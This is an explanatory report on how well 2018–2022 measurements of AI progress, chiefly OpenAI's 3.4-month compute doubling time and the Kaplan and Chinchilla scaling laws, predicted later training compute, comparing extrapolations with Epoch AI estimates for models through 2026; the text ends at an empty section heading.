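# How well AI progress measurements from 2018–2022 predicted later developments

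## What was measured between 2018 and 2022, and what would count as a good prediction?

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers at the artificial intelligence companies OpenAI and DeepMind published several measurements of progress in the field. One tracked how much computation was used to train the largest systems, and another tracked how much better methods reduced the computation needed. Two more described how steadily a language model, a system that reads and writes text, improves as it gets bigger and is trained on more text. The OpenAI researchers in particular wanted politicians and officials to use their numbers. All of these measurements can now be compared with several years of later systems.

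### Training, compute and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, and training is the process of setting them. The network takes in an example, such as a photograph or some text, and produces an answer. A program measures the error, then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error slightly. Developers repeat this process over a huge number of examples. The first stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in existing text.

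Nearly all the computation in that cycle consists of additions and multiplications. One such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its final training run. This total excludes failed experiments before the run and the computing done later when people use the model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave a rule of thumb of about six FLOP per parameter for every token, two to produce the guess and four to work backwards from the error. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. OpenAI's researchers preferred a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. In that unit, the same model takes about 1.4 petaflop/s-days to train.

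Pretraining has a built-in measure of progress, called the loss. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. For example, the penalty is 2.3 if that probability was one in ten and 1.6 if it was one in five. The loss is the average penalty on text the model has not seen, so lower is better. No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable. Researchers fit a formula, called a scaling law, to many training runs to predict the loss from the model's size, the amount of training data or the training compute.

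A doubling time is the number of months a quantity takes to double at a constant rate. Yearly growth is two raised to the power of twelve divided by the doubling time. A doubling time of 3.4 months gives about 3.53 doublings a year, or growth of about 11.5 times (2^3.53). A doubling time of 16 months gives three quarters of a doubling, or about 1.7 times. The usual comparison is Moore's law, which here means the long-observed tendency of computing per dollar to double every two years. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks such trends, estimates that training compute for frontier language models (the largest of their day) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

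| Doubling time | Quantity | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | Compute in the largest training runs, from 2012 to the 2018 analysis | 11.5-fold | about 200,000-fold |
| 5.2 months | Training compute of frontier language models since 2020 | 5-fold | about 3,000-fold |
| 16 months | Efficiency of training methods for image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | about 13-fold |
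| 24 months | Moore's law | 1.4-fold | about 6-fold |

The top two rows differ by less than two months, which amounts to a factor of about 70 after five years.

### The four measurements

- May 2018, Dario Amodei, Danny Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI. In OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), they reported that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The total rise was more than 300,000-fold, against sevenfold under Moore's law.
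- January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as size, data and compute grow. On their fit, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent.
- May 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months.
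- March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they fed them, and that size and data should grow in equal proportion.

Kaplan and colleagues were the first to set out such laws systematically for language models. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) traces the idea to Hestness and colleagues, who found predictable scaling across several kinds of task in 2017.

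Unlike the two scaling results, the two doubling times describe change over time. A scaling law relates an amount of compute to a level of loss, so a reader who wants a date from it also has to forecast spending and hardware, and either the law or the forecast could be wrong. The doubling times combine more directly. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold rise in compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency up to 2018 to get a 7.5 million-fold rise in what they called effective compute, the compute someone would have needed to reach the 2018 results by simply enlarging the models of 2012. They described this part of their paper as more speculative than the rest.

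### Why company researchers measured AI for governments

In April 2018, before OpenAI published any of these numbers, its strategy and communications director, Jack Clark, raised AI measurement and forecasting with Congress. This was one of three main topics in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018), along with ethics and the workforce.

Hernandez explained the reason for the measurements in an interview, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Some people were calling AI the most important technology in the world, while others would discuss only what it could already do, and a politician listening to both had no good way to judge between them. Measurements would provide evidence for that debate. The team wrote its blog posts for any decision-maker, and colleagues could then present the results to congressional committees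 in person.

Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher, and Clark, who had by then moved to the AI company Anthropic, made the fullest case a year later in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that governments lacked detailed and timely information about AI, so companies kept surprising them. They cited Moore's law as a precedent because it had let policymakers plan for how much computing power a given sum would buy in a given year. They also warned that if governments did not build their own capacity to measure AI, companies would fund measurement that served narrow commercial interests.

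That warning applies to the four measurements above, since they all came from companies that were training large models themselves. Hernandez remarked that the head of a chip company could show the compute graph to investors as proof of demand. The companies published their methods, and OpenAI included sample calculations, so their stake in the results did not necessarily distort the measurements. That stake is still a good reason to check the numbers against data that outsiders collected.

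### What the authors did and did not predict

"AI and Compute" comes closest to a forecast, though a guarded one. It says it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", and gives reasons on both sides. New chips were coming, and the largest runs used hardware that cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. But cost would eventually limit how many chips a developer could use at once, and physics would limit the chips themselves. The post says the trend might last "several more years" if the economic incentive was there, but that past trends alone could not settle how long. A later addendum says future compute use is very uncertain.

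Hernandez and Brown were more reluctant to forecast efficiency. In *AI and Efficiency*, the OpenAI blog post on their result, they wrote that they "don't speculate" on how far the trend would extend, because a credible forecast would take substantial work and they would rather not attempt one than do it badly. But they also noted that Moore's law dates from a time when a circuit had 64 transistors, and that naively extending it predicted the smartphone. They asked what decades of similar progress in algorithms would lead to. They were not sure, but the question moved them modestly towards expecting powerful AI.

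Kaplan and colleagues expected larger language models to keep performing better and to learn more from each piece of text, and they gave equations for the improvement. They also listed their doubts, including that they had no solid theory of why the laws held and so could not know when to trust them. Their equations contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, so the laws had to break down by that point at the latest. They judged that point to be "many orders of magnitude away", but DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, used about 6,700 petaflop/s-days, which is within the factor-of-ten margin of error.

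Hoffmann and colleagues went furthest, because they made a prediction and then tested it. From more than 400 smaller training runs, they calculated that Gopher's compute budget would have suited a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters. They trained one with 70 billion, called Chinchilla, on roughly four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on nearly every task they tried. They cautioned that they had only two comparable runs at large scale, and that they saw a slight curve where their method assumed a straight line, so even the smaller model sizes they recommended might be too large. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the resulting rule of thumb, about 20 tokens for every parameter, is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may sensibly train a smaller model for longer, because it will be cheaper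 to run.

Some readers claimed more for scaling laws than Kaplan and colleagues, who had measured loss. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would mean better results on useful language tasks, and warned that a smooth curve could hide abrupt changes in ability. Whittlestone and Clark nevertheless wrote that scaling laws give a high-level indication of the capabilities of systems that nobody has built yet. Clark knew the work well, having given feedback on drafts of the Kaplan paper.

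For this reason, scoring only the forecasts that the authors wrote down would be too generous. A warning against confidence that a trend will stop can hardly be proved wrong, because it is consistent with the trend stopping the following year. But the same authors told policymakers to get ahead of the trend and showed them a straight line on a graph, and people extend straight lines. Hernandez himself told Koehler and colleagues that one of the most reliable ways to forecast is to take a line and suppose that it continues. The assessment should also include the extrapolations that readers drew, without automatically blaming a bad one on whoever made the measurement.

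### Four tests of a measurement

A number of this kind can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to ask four questions separately.

1. Was the number right for its own data?
2. Did the trend continue?
3. Did the quantity keep tracking what AI systems can do?
4. Did acting on the number lead to sound policy?

The accuracy of the original data depends on the individual estimates and on which results are included. For the compute trend, the choice of results could matter more. OpenAI aimed to estimate each model's compute to within a factor of two or three, and a threefold error at one end of a 300,000-fold rise shifts the doubling time by only about a third of a month. But OpenAI picked results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate it, and a different selection might have given a different slope.

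A prediction that a trend will continue in "the short term" has no end date, so a verdict after two years may differ from one after eight. The equivalent check for a scaling law is whether later, larger models fell on the curve, regardless of when they appeared.

The link between compute and ability is harder to judge. Amodei, Hernandez and colleagues chose compute partly because they could count it, whereas data and new ideas are difficult to track. They believed that compute per model was the figure most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. Hernandez thought that measurement of AI progress fell far short of company accounting, which tracks revenue and costs and so measures very nearly what the company cares about. The compute post also contains a counterexample. The Transformer, the 2017 network design behind the language models above, needed 0.089 petaflop/s-days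 in its original experiments, while an earlier neural translation system had taken 79. Someone who tracked only the largest runs would have missed it. Compute could also keep growing while abilities stalled, or slow down while better methods improved abilities quickly.

The policy test can give a different result from the other three. Hernandez suggested that before arguing over how likely something is, you should work out how likely it would have to be for you to act differently, a threshold he called a decision boundary. A government considering buying computers for its universities might make the same decision whether compute was growing fivefold or elevenfold a year, in which case an error in the doubling time would matter little. A legal duty that begins at a fixed number of FLOP is much more vulnerable to such errors, because it depends on that number continuing to pick out the systems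 lawmakers had in mind.

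## Did training compute keep doubling every 3.4 months?

The compute used in the largest training runs kept growing after 2018, but by a factor of four or five a year, not the eleven or twelve that doubling every 3.4 months would produce. The 3.4-month figure was a fair summary of the data behind it, but those data covered only fifteen systems over a little more than five years, and the largest was an unusual kind of system.

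### How OpenAI got the number

OpenAI's chart ran from image-recognition networks of 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two DeepMind systems published in late 2017 that learned games by playing against themselves. For most of the fifteen systems, the researchers counted the additions and multiplications needed to pass one training example through the network. They tripled that count to allow for working backwards from the error, then multiplied it by the number of examples and the number of times the network went through them.

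When a paper left out the details needed for that, they estimated compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by each chip's rated speed, the training time, and the fraction of the rated speed they thought the chips had achieved. For graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, they usually assumed this fraction was 33 per cent.

For AlexNet they could do both. Its authors had trained it for between five and six days on two GPUs, each with a rated speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s, so the hardware method gives:

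2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

To count the operations, they needed three facts. AlexNet performs about 0.75 billion paired multiplications and additions per image, it trained on 1.2 million images, and it went through them 90 times. Each pair is two operations, and the factor of three covers the backward step:

0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP ≈ 0.0056 petaflop/s-days

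OpenAI, with slightly different rounding, gives 0.0058 and 0.0054. The two methods also agreed well for the other systems for which OpenAI shows both. The widest gap was for Neural Architecture Search, a 2016 project in which one network designed others, where counting gave 22 petaflop/s-days and the hardware method gave 31. That gap is well within OpenAI's stated margin of error, a factor of two or three. In most cases, the researchers also confirmed the details with the original authors.

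Training compute rose more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, or about 18 doublings in 61 months. Those two systems alone give a doubling time of about 3.4 months, the same as the line fitted to all fifteen systems.

In 2019 OpenAI added older systems to its analysis of training compute, starting with the perceptron of 1959, an early neural network. Before 2012, compute had doubled roughly every two years, in step with Moore's law. The older estimates could be off by a factor of ten, but errors of that size hardly change the growth rate over half a century. Booms and busts in AI funding had little visible effect on the trend. Growth therefore appeared to have sped up abruptly in 2012, with no sign of slowing since.

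### Where the line led

One test is to extend the trend from its highest point, AlphaGo Zero, which appeared in October 2017. Its training used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP on the usual later estimate, though OpenAI's own figures imply about half that. Doubling every 3.4 months gives 19 doublings over the next 65 months, or growth of about 570,000 times, so the largest training run of March 2023 should have used about 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, the language model it released that month, so the extrapolation is about 8,000 times too high.

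That test is harsh, because AlphaGo Zero stood well above the line that OpenAI had fitted through all its points. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, plotted newer systems on the same chart and found that the compute of the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. By 2021, staying on the line would have taken roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Continuing from that level at 3.4 months per doubling gives about 3 × 10^27 FLOP for March 2023, still 160 times too high.

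The largest known training run of 2025 was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July. Epoch AI estimates that it used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. There is little evidence for 2026. In September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the year's biggest models at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and gives Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the probable example. Another forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, calculates that a data centre due in 2026 could support a run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Both figures are outsiders' estimates, and the second is for the data centre's capacity rather than an actual run. The last row of the table below uses the lower of the two and assumes a mid-year date.

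| Run | Estimate (FLOP) | 3.4-month doubling from AlphaGo Zero | 3.4-month doubling from the fitted line, as read in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^29 (8,000 times too high) | 3 × 10^27 (160 times too high) |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^31 (100,000 times too high) | 1 × 10^30 (2,000 times too high) |
| Largest run of 2026, unconfirmed | 1.3 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^32 (400,000 times too high) | 1 × 10^31 (8,000 times too high) |

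Some of these estimates are rough. Epoch AI still uses OpenAI's two methods, but developers now publish less, so it sometimes has to infer compute from a model's test scores. Its methods guide, *Estimation*, classes the GPT-4 figure as speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. A speculative figure could be 31 times too high or too low. Even at the top of that range, GPT-4's training compute would fall short of the gentler extrapolation by a factor of five.

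The training runs extrapolated for 2025 are also physically infeasible. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. At that rate, the AlphaGo Zero extrapolation for July 2025 implies a run on ten billion GPUs, and the lower extrapolation implies one on 200 million.

### What larger samples found

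Sevilla, Heim and colleagues made the first thorough check in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). They collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, mostly ones that had advanced the state of the art and were heavily cited. They used OpenAI's methods to estimate training compute when developers had not published a total. To get an interval for each doubling time, they refitted the trend on 1,000 random resamples of the data, each time also shifting every compute estimate at random by up to a factor of two.

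They then limited their data to OpenAI's period, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017. The remaining 31 systems, twice as many as OpenAI had used, gave a doubling time of 3.7 months. So OpenAI's choice of systems had not distorted the trend much, and its 3.4-month figure was about right for the period it covered.

The 95 per cent interval ran from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which corresponds to between about 4-fold and 19-fold growth per year. OpenAI gave an error for each system but not for the doubling time, and its interval would probably have been wider because it had half as many systems. The data were therefore compatible with the slower growth that followed, but the single figure of 3.4 months did not show this.

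Over the full decade from 2012 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.7 months. They also separated out what they called large-scale models, the ones with far more compute than others of the same date, and these had doubled only about every 10 months since 2016. (For the years before 2010 they got 21 months, close to OpenAI's two years.)

Two years later Epoch AI, which treats the 2022 paper as its own earlier work, repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates. It defined frontier models as those among the ten largest at release. In every resample, a line with a bend fitted their training compute better than a straight line. The bend most likely came in early 2018, but could plausibly have come at any time from late 2016 to mid-2019. After the bend, compute grew 4.2-fold a year.

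The newest figure, 5-fold growth a year since 2020, comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026. It covers only the five largest language models at each date. For all notable models since 2010, Epoch AI's regression on 428 systems gives 4.7-fold growth a year.

| Analysis | Systems and period | Number of systems | Growth per year (interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
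| 2018 | Selected large results, 2012–2017 | 15 | 11.5-fold (none given) | 3.4 months |
| 2022 | Milestone systems, same period | 31 | 9.5-fold (3.8 to 19) | 3.7 months |
| 2022 | Milestone systems, 2012–2022 | 91 | 4.3-fold (3.5 to 5.5) | 5.7 months |
| 2022 | Large-scale models, 2016–2022 | 19 | 2.2-fold (1.4 to 2.9) | 10.7 months |
| 2024 | Frontier models after 2018, without two AlphaGo systems | not given | 4.2-fold (3.6 to 4.9) | 5.8 months |
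| 2024 | The same, with the AlphaGo systems | not given | 3.3-fold (2.8 to 4.1) | 7.0 months |
| 2026 | Frontier language models since 2020 | not given | 5-fold (4 to 6) | 5.2 months |

The 2022 intervals are at 95 per cent and the later ones at 90 per cent. None of the later rows comes near 11.5-fold a year, even at the top of its interval. The later estimates are not independent checks on one another, though, because they all use one group's database.

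### The AlphaGo problem

Two rows in the table differ only in whether they include AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, two versions of DeepMind's Go program from the same year. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identifies them as the first systems trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, over ten times the compute of any earlier system. It lists no other published model with similar compute until 2020.

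An outlier like AlphaGo Zero affects the trend differently depending on where the series ends. In 2018 it was at the end of the data and made the trend line steeper. In any later series it is in the middle, so it makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterward. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, record training compute grew only about 2.6-fold a year.

Most of its compute went into simulating games, which then served as training data. A language model, by contrast, learns from text that people have already written, and training compute figures don't include the effort of writing it. Epoch AI gave this difference as a reason for leaving the two systems out of its preferred trend in 2024.

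Epoch AI's current database lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 500 times less than the earlier estimate. Epoch AI gives no reason there, but the new figure most likely leaves out the compute used for self-play games. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the database, explains that Epoch AI can calculate training compute either from chip time or from the updates to the network's parameters. The second method would not include the compute for those games.

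With the revised figure, compute rose about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero instead of 300,000-fold, and the doubling time over those five years becomes 5.8 months instead of 3.4. That is almost exactly what the later studies found. OpenAI made no arithmetical mistake, since DeepMind's chips did perform the operations it counted. The difference comes from a definition that most readers would have skipped over.

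The trend was steep even without AlphaGo Zero. Google's neural translation system of September 2016 already used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which gives a doubling time of 3.5 months between the two. But the translation system's compute figure was among the least certain on OpenAI's chart. The hardware that Google reported implied only about 2.5 petaflop/s-days. Google's production version had used far more data, so OpenAI assumed an increase of between tenfold and a hundredfold and multiplied by the geometric midpoint, about 32.

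Some of the early points were also very low. DQN, a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games, appeared more than a year after AlexNet but used about 200 times less compute. OpenAI described its trend as one in the largest training runs, but DQN was far from the largest of 2013. A low point near the start makes a fitted line steeper, as does a high point at the end, and with only fifteen points, a single one can change the slope considerably.

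### One trend that slowed, or two trends merged?

In one of two interpretations that Sevilla and colleagues offered for the change after 2017, training compute followed a single trend, doubling every 3.7 months up to AlphaZero and every 4.5 months from then until early 2022. On this reading, OpenAI measured the faster period, and averaging over the decade gives a slower rate.

On the second reading, there were two groups of systems. Training compute for ordinary research models doubled every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months afterward, so its growth rate barely changed. Around late 2015, a few companies began to spend far more than anyone else, and the training compute of their models jumped to roughly a hundred times that of ordinary models. It then grew more slowly than compute in the first group. OpenAI's series started with models from the first group and ended with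 models from the second, so its trend line combined ordinary growth with a one-time jump that nobody could repeat every year.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" favours the second reading, which treats the large-scale models as a separate group, because it better fits what happened after 2017 and because spending on the big projects was out of line with the past. The paper cites an estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3 three years later. But it presents the division as uncertain. The large-scale models were first picked out by eye, and a statistical cut-off was chosen afterwards to match. More than a dozen systems could have gone on either side, although moving the cut-off changed the large group's doubling time only from about 10 to about 12 months. In the narrow window up to the end of 2017, that group had just seven members.

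The single-trend reading is also open to doubt. The intervals for the 3.7- and 4.5-month doubling times overlap almost completely, so there is no firm evidence of a slowdown across all milestone systems. The evidence is much stronger for the frontier models in Epoch AI's later study, and it holds when the AlphaGo systems are excluded. It therefore seems most likely that the 3.4-month figure was partly an artefact of combining unlike systems and partly the result of a real burst of growth from a very low starting point, discussed in the next section.

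Language models later had a similar period of fast growth. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, not far below OpenAI's rate. Language models had started small and were catching up with the largest AI models of other kinds. After they caught up, around the middle of 2020, compute growth for the largest language models slowed to about 5-fold a year. Extrapolating from only the catch-up years would have overestimated later growth, as OpenAI's trend did.

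### Growth from GPT-3 onwards

If the later growth estimates are right, they should match the compute used in the record training runs that OpenAI's trend line missed. Epoch AI tested this in 2024 by starting from GPT-3, which used 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, and projecting 4-fold and 5-fold annual growth to the release dates of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The same calculation can be applied to xAI's two models from 2025.

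| Model | Date | Estimate (FLOP) | 4-fold a year from GPT-3 | 5-fold a year from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 |

All four results fall between the two projections. Epoch AI already had GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra in its data when it estimated the growth rate, so the Grok models, which came out after the analysis, are a better test. The unconfirmed figure of 1.3 × 10^27 for 2026 would fall on the 4-fold line.

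Rahman and colleagues also forecast in April 2024 that, at 4-fold growth, the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year. The forecast missed by very little for a trend of this kind. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass that level was Grok 3, which came out about seven weeks after the year ended.

Epoch AI also tested whether such a forecast was possible in 2020, using only systems from before GPT-3. Up to then, training compute had grown 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Projections at 3-fold and 7-fold a year put GPT-4 between 7 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that contains the later estimate. By July 2025 the two projections are nearly 80 times apart, at about 9 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^27 FLOP, with Grok 4 in between. A careful forecaster in 2020 would have given a wide but correct range, and would already have had good reason to reject 11.5-fold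 annual growth.

These rates describe the largest runs, and the largest run does not always produce the best model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, its leading model of August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the compute used in the largest run to date grew about 24-fold.

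## Why did the growth of training compute slow, and who expected it?

Several people warned early on that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, mainly because nobody would be able to pay for it. Growth did slow, but years before it reached any of the limits they had calculated, when the largest training runs still cost around ten million dollars or less. The most plausible reason, though not a certain one, is that developers had been using existing computing capacity and then had to build more.

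### Carey's estimate of what anyone could afford

Two months after OpenAI published its trend, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long the trend could last before it became unaffordable. He based this on the cost of the largest training run so far, how fast that cost was rising, and the most that anyone would spend.

Carey started from AlphaGo Zero and guessed that it had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, compute grows tenfold in 0.97 years. The price of computation was falling only tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so Carey concluded that the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey's formula contains a small error, and subtracting the rate of price decline from the rate of compute growth gives 1.05 to 1.28 years, which would bring each limit forward by a few months.

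Carey set the spending ceiling at $20 billion for a private company, roughly what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. The ceiling for the US government was $200 billion, or 1 per cent of GDP, about the share that went to the Manhattan Project at its peak. Companies would therefore reach their ceiling after 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government after 5 or 6. If specialised chips made computation a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend could last another 3 or 4 years. The full range was 3.5 to 10 years, and Carey stressed that these were upper bounds.

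OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, was much less cautious than his company's blog post. Carey noted that Brockman had recently told a House committee, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years", and called the prediction bold. The prediction was wrong. GPT-4, released near the end of those five years, used far less training compute than the trend predicted.

Carey's upper bounds held, but they do not explain the slowdown, which had probably begun before Carey wrote. GPT-3 cost about as much in 2020 as Carey thought AlphaGo Zero had cost in 2017, and well under a thousandth of Carey's ceiling on private spending.

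Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million, a fortieth of the $20 billion that Carey thought a company could spend on one run. But total compute budgets have gone far past $20 billion. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Carey underestimated how much AI companies would spend on computing, but they spread the money over many training runs, experiments and the work of serving users.

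The slower growth also delayed a milestone that Carey had used in thinking about human-level AI, the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. The median of several widely varying estimates is about 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the 2018 trend had continued, a training run would have passed that level by about the start of 2022. Grok 4 came close to it in July 2025.

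In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Ben Garfinkel argued that the same trend could just as easily be a reason to expect very capable systems later rather than sooner. *On AI and Compute* summarises his argument that if recent progress had needed such huge increases in compute, each further advance might be expensive too, and the pace could not last. Compute growth did slow, but AI systems have still advanced far beyond those of 2018.

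### Lyzhov, and Lohn and Musser

Lyzhov checked the trend in 2021 and estimated that it had ended at about the time OpenAI published it, which agrees well with Epoch AI's later estimate. Lyzhov also calculated that a training run that had kept up with the trend would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion by 2021.

But measuring from AlphaGo Zero exaggerated the slowdown, and Lyzhov did not forecast that the compute used in the largest runs would keep doubling less than once every three years. A reader who extrapolated that rate would have expected GPT-4 to use about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, 35 times too low, and Grok 4 to use about 10^24 FLOP, 500 times too low.

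Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made the fullest case that the trend was unsustainable. They based their estimates on the price of renting Google's AI chips, which was about $450 per petaflop/s-day if the chips ran at full speed. A model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million. If the trend continued, the cost would pass that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023 and US GDP in June 2026. If the price of computation halved every two years, the cost would pass GDP only 11 months later.

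Lohn and Musser then asked whether enough chips existed. They estimated that data centres were receiving 35 million AI chips a year and that each chip lasted three years. By the end of 2025, a single model on the trend line would need all of those chips for their full three-year lives. As they suspected, their estimate of supply was far too high. It implies a three-year total of 105 million chips, each running at 163 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* later put the world's entire stock at the equivalent of just over 15 million Nvidia H100s. At the H100's rated speed of about 10^15 operations per second, that is slightly less computing power than Lohn and Musser thought data centres would have by the end of 2022. The error made little difference to their argument, because the trend is so steep that a tenfold mistake in supply moves the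 date by only about a year.

The last limit Lohn and Musser described was engineering. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, so developers had to split each copy across many and pass results between them. The Megatron-Turing model of 2021 ran on 4,480 GPUs, with each copy spread over 280. They called the resulting congestion arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted whether developers could split the work much further. Developers did find ways to do so. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, GPT-4 was trained on about 24,000 GPUs and Grok 3 on about 100,000 much faster ones.

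Lohn and Musser expected the 3.4-month doubling in training compute to break down within two or three years, if it had not already. They wrote that it had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, but their own calculations showed that it had already broken down, with GPT-3 using less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date.

They also guessed how much compute GPT-4 would need. They assumed it would have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and used the scaling equations of Kaplan and colleagues to get at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, at a cost of about $200 million. That is 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, less than double Epoch AI's estimate for the real GPT-4. The match was lucky, because under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind published two months later, a model of the size they assumed would have needed nearly 1,000 times as much compute.

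Lohn and Musser's larger mistake was to treat the end of one growth rate as the end of rapid scaling. They expected future progress to come mostly from efficiency and specialised applications rather than from large increases in compute. CSET's follow-up, *Summary of Scaling AI*, likewise found that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. But the compute used in the largest training run grew about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Lohn and Musser considered $2 billion a very high price for one model, though one a nation-state could afford, and thought anyone was unlikely to spend as much as the Higgs search had cost in the near future. No known training run has cost that much. However, the largest data centre cost about $35 billion to build, according to Epoch AI, and companies rather than governments paid for it.

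### Why the bend came around 2018

Cost and chip supply would have stopped training compute from growing at its earlier rate into the mid-2020s, but they do not explain why growth slowed in about 2018, when a large technology company could easily afford the largest training runs.

Epoch AI tentatively attributes the timing to what it calls a compute overhang. Until about 2018, AI experiments were small compared with the computing power available. Once researchers saw that larger networks worked better, they could quickly scale up training by using more of that power. Training runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which take longer to pay for and build.

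Two GPUs trained AlexNet in less than a week. By a rough calculation, a run of 10^22 FLOP at the same speed per chip would take more than 7,000 GPUs a full month, or more than 700 chips ten times as fast. GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, needed what Lohn and Musser described as effectively one of the five largest supercomputers in the world. AlphaGo Zero had used far more than 10^22 FLOP in 2017, but DeepMind could use the AI chips of its parent company, Google, and few other developers had anything similar.

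The explanation also fits the later slowdown in the growth of language models' training compute, which came after they had caught up with the largest systems of other kinds. But Epoch AI is not confident in the explanation, and the timing of the bend is too uncertain to link it closely to any single threshold.

Stagnant hardware prices may have contributed to the slowdown. Lohn and Musser found that the price of a standard computation had not fallen since 2017. Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 offered only 5 per cent more full-precision operations per dollar than its predecessor, although developers gained speed by using less precise arithmetic. But the effect of stagnant prices is too small to be the main cause, because prices had never fallen fast enough for an end to the decline to explain such a large drop in growth.

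### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

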